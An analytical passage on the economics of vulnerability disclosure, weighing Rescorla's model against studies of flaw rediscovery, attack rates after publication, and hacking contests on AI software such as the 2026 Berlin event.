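| Harm added, H | 1,000 | 100 |
| Effect of reporting | 880 more break-ins | 200 fewer break-ins |
| Value of p at which reporting breaks even | 83% | 10% |

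Raising p to 30% in the slow case would not change the answer, since the harm avoided would still be only 360 break-ins.

Rescorla made several assumptions that favour reporting. He assumed that anyone who rediscovered a flaw would be a criminal, although it might be another honest researcher, and he ignored the cost of searching for flaws. But he left out some possible benefits. He didn't count embarrassment as a reason for vendors to write safer code, because he saw no good evidence that it works, and he excluded research into new kinds of flaw, which he thought might well be worthwhile. He accepted that the case for reporting is stronger when criminals are already using the flaw, as they were with Ray.

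The answer also changes if the vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. For a hosted service, H is close to zero, so reporting is worthwhile at almost any value of p. Rescorla thought vendors generally couldn't fix open-source programs without revealing the flaw, and most model servers and gateways are open source.

He expected S to be small because widespread secret attacks would soon attract attention, and he cited an estimate that flaws leak about a month after criminals discover them. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Tödtmann (2004) objected that a small group could use a secret flaw in a large automated attack, such as a worm. The secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitras later found in Symantec's records partly support both views. They lasted most of a year on average, but most reached very few computers. If those computers were unusually valuable targets, as they may have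 been, a count of machines would understate S.

### Whether software runs out of flaws

If researchers were using up the flaws in a program, they should find fewer as it ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a US government database. He found no clear trend in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

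Rescorla's results do not show that the supply of flaws is endless. Two of the four systems had only 39 and 51 recorded flaws, too few to reveal a slow decline, and he acknowledged his data were poor. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years.

Rescorla argued that even this would not settle the matter, because people prefer harm later to harm now, a preference economists express as a discount rate. If criminals would eventually find every flaw, a rate of 3% a year makes the delayed harm equivalent to 89% of the same harm today, and a rate of 12% makes it 66%. At the lower rate, reporting would be worthwhile only if discovery by criminals did at least 12% more harm than publication. At the higher rate, it would have to do at least 52% more. Rescorla thought both unlikely. If secret attacks can last most of a year,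 12% more harm seems much more likely than he supposed.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) looked for a decline in a better way, by separating old code from new across fifteen versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. They found that 62% of the reported flaws had been in the code since the study began, and that people reported fewer of these old flaws over time. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable, although current developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

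Reports may also fall partly because fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people writing security fixes rose and fell with the number of fixes. Still, the OpenBSD results are the best evidence against Rescorla's fourth step, because they suggest that repairing stable code does leave fewer flaws to find.

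AI software is rarely as stable as OpenBSD, where 61% of the code had not changed since the study began. Developers of AI tools such as Ollama sometimes rewrite large parts of a program at once, so fixing this year's code may do little for next year's users, though it does help anyone still running the current version.

### How often two people find the same flaw

When a critic objected that researchers tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) replied that the rate of rediscovery was an open question. Two studies from 2017 reported very different rates.

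In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart used the records of a private group that develops exploits to check which of its 207 exploits relied on flaws that outsiders had since found and made public. Over 14 years, about 40% did. An owner who threw out the publicly known flaws at the end of each year would have discarded 5.76% of the collection in the median year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' records of flaws instead. They counted a rediscovery when a second, independent person or team reported a flaw the vendor had already recorded. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity.

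| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| **Total** | **2,679** | **340** | **12.7%** |

The studies differ partly because they cover different people. A group that sells exploits wants flaws that others will miss, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that it looks in different places and uses different methods from people who report bugs. Researchers who report flaws in Chrome often use similar tools to one another. Herr and colleagues also counted cases in which an outsider and Google's automated testing found the same flaw.

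The gap between the 5.76% and 12.7% estimates is also smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart's average of 6.9 years before a flaw becomes public comes from a model that assumes a constant risk of discovery. Under that model, outsiders would find 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13%, of flaws within the first year, which is close to the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*. The 6.9-year average is based on 127 exploits whose history was clear, while the 5.76% figure also takes in flaws whose status was unknown or that had disappeared when developers rewrote the code.

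The estimates still differ widely over shorter periods. Within three months, a second person had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. Ablon and Bogart's figure for 90 days is 0.87%, and even the constant-risk calculation gives only 3.5%. Most second reports to Chrome and Android came within a month of the first, which suggests that something, such as a new tool or a recent discovery in nearby code, often leads several people to the same code at once.

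Vendors' records probably miss many rediscoveries, because few people report a flaw after the patch is out. An OpenSSL contact told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project may patch within seven days. OpenSSL's records list only one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, although two teams found it within days of each other. Less serious flaws may also be rediscovered more often. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its researchers had rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level below.

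Neither study measures p directly. Lawfare notes that critics of secrecy have a slightly different concern from how often secret flaws become public. Neither set of records includes criminals who find a flaw and tell no one.

### What contest collisions add

Contests provide more recent evidence. At the 2026 Berlin contest, nine of the 23 successful attacks on AI software (39%) used at least one flaw that someone already knew about. In 2025, four of eight did. Both shares are well above the 2017 estimates, but for several reasons they exaggerate how often people rediscover an ordinary flaw.

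Many contestants target the same popular products. Many also use similar coding agents, which may lead them to the same parts of a program. Vendors search their own products before the event too, and a vendor's discovery is poor evidence of what criminals would have found. An attack that chains several bugs is also more likely to include a known one than an attack that uses a single bug.

The share is also calculated from entries, so it can be higher than the share of flaws that more than one team found. Suppose ten teams succeed, four with the same new flaw and six with a different flaw each. Three of the ten entries (30%) are collisions, but only one of the seven flaws (14%) has more than one finder. In Berlin, the four collisions over Anthropic's products may have involved only one or two bugs.

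Other features of a contest hide rediscovery. Nobody counts a collision when a patch breaks an entry just before the event, as Mozilla's patch for Firefox did, or when a researcher such as flex0geek never gets to demonstrate an entry. The true rediscovery rate for popular AI tools could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

Rescorla's inequality can be rearranged to show that reporting is worthwhile only if S/H, the ratio of secret harm to public harm, is greater than (1 − p)/p, so the result depends on the rate p.

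| Estimate used for p | Value | S must exceed H by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.76% | 16.4 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| AI entries at Berlin 2026 | 39% | 1.6 |

These figures overstate the benefit of disclosure because they count everyone who rediscovers a vulnerability as a criminal. Even at the contest's rate of rediscovery, disclosure would reduce harm only if secret attacks did over one and a half times as much harm as the attacks that follow publication. More rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting, but where users update slowly, no realistic value of p is high enough to justify it unless secret attacks do a great deal of damage.

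Collisions also reduce what a contest contributes. If the vendor already knows about a flaw, demonstrating it reveals nothing new to fix, though it does show that outsiders can find and use the flaw. That should make fixing it a higher priority, although NVIDIA was slow to fix the Triton flaw that FuzzingLabs demonstrated.

### Whether publication brings attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure the extra attacks, the main component of H. They took traffic recorded by 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for the signatures of attacks on 328 flaws. Some of these flaws were secret during the early periods and became public later. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328.

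In the simplest analysis, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and a later patch removed 0.48. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added 0.11 attacks and the patch added another 0.17. When they also allowed for the time since each event, a patch for a public flaw again reduced attacks.

The disagreement over patches makes the exact figures unreliable. But the study consistently found more attacks when a flaw and its patch came out together, as they do in most coordinated disclosure. In the simpler analyses, the increase was 0.25 to 0.28 attacks per machine per day, although the lower figure could be due to chance. The first attack came after an average of 16 days when a patch accompanied the news and 40 days when it did not. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches give attackers useful information.

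This supports the first step of Rescorla's argument, but it does not show that disclosure increased the number of break-ins, because attempts against patched machines do no harm. If attempts rise from one a day to three while the share of vulnerable machines falls from 100% to 20%, successful attacks fall from 1 to 0.6 a day. The study also had no control over which flaws became public or when. Vendors may have hurried to patch the flaws that attackers were most likely to want, and attacks on those would have risen anyway.

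How a flaw is published also affects attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared real attacks on flaws that researchers had immediately published in full with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks was about the same, but more of it came early.

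If attackers have limited time, a newly published flaw may draw some of their attacks away from other flaws. Rescorla's H would then overstate the harm added, because some of those attacks would have happened anyway through a different flaw. But removing a flaw would also bring less benefit, because attackers could switch to another. For example, an intruder who finds one Langflow flaw patched can try the other eleven that attackers are known to have used.

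There seems to be no comparable study of contest flaws. The five flaws traced from the 2025 Berlin contest had no reported attacks before they were patched, and only the Redis flaw had a recorded attack afterwards. Rescorla could argue that the Redis flaw did no known harm in the 13 years before Wiz found it. Wiz could reply that nobody was watching for attacks on an unknown flaw, and that owners who updated promptly are now safe from anyone else who finds it.

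A fair test would match contest flaws with flaws of similar severity that researchers reported quietly in the same products, then count attacks on both over equal periods. It would need years of results because, if attackers use contest flaws at VulnCheck's 1.4% rate for all flaws, they will use only one or two of the 98 from October, far too few to compare.

### How AI changes both sides of the argument

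AI weakens Rescorla's claim that someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw. If defenders and criminals can run similar models on the same code, they will probably find some of the same flaws, as Calif and Wiz did in PHP. AI may also increase S, because a small group could use a secret flaw against many more targets before anyone notices, which worried Tödtmann.

Other changes support Rescorla's argument. Anthropic's thousands of reports suggest that ordinary software has so many undiscovered flaws that removing one makes little difference. Attackers have also tried to exploit flaws in AI tools within hours of an advisory. If AI helps them do this more often, H rises for everyone who takes days to update.

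AI could undermine Rescorla's argument by finding most of a program's flaws instead of a few, a possibility he had no reason to consider. But developers would also have to fix those flaws. Suppose that developers add 30 flaws a year to a program, and researchers find 40% of the existing flaws each year. If the developers fix every reported flaw, the total settles at 30 / 0.4 = 75. If they fix only half, it settles at 30 / 0.2 = 150, and researchers would have to find 80% of the flaws each year to bring it back to 75. The unfixed reports would also pile up.

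For AI software, the balance therefore depends on the product. A coding agent that updates itself within a day has a small H, so its users gain from contests even if rediscovery is uncommon. A gateway such as LiteLLM is a harder case, because companies install it themselves, may update it late, and store valuable keys in it. Keeping its flaws secret is also risky, because several people were finding the same ones within weeks.

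Rescorla advised putting less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from attacks and getting patches installed. Automatic updates would lower H, which would make reporting worthwhile at a lower p. Pwn2Own pays only for finding flaws. Huntr used to pay people who wrote fixes as well, but it has closed that programme. None of the contests pays anyone to get fixes installed on users' machines.
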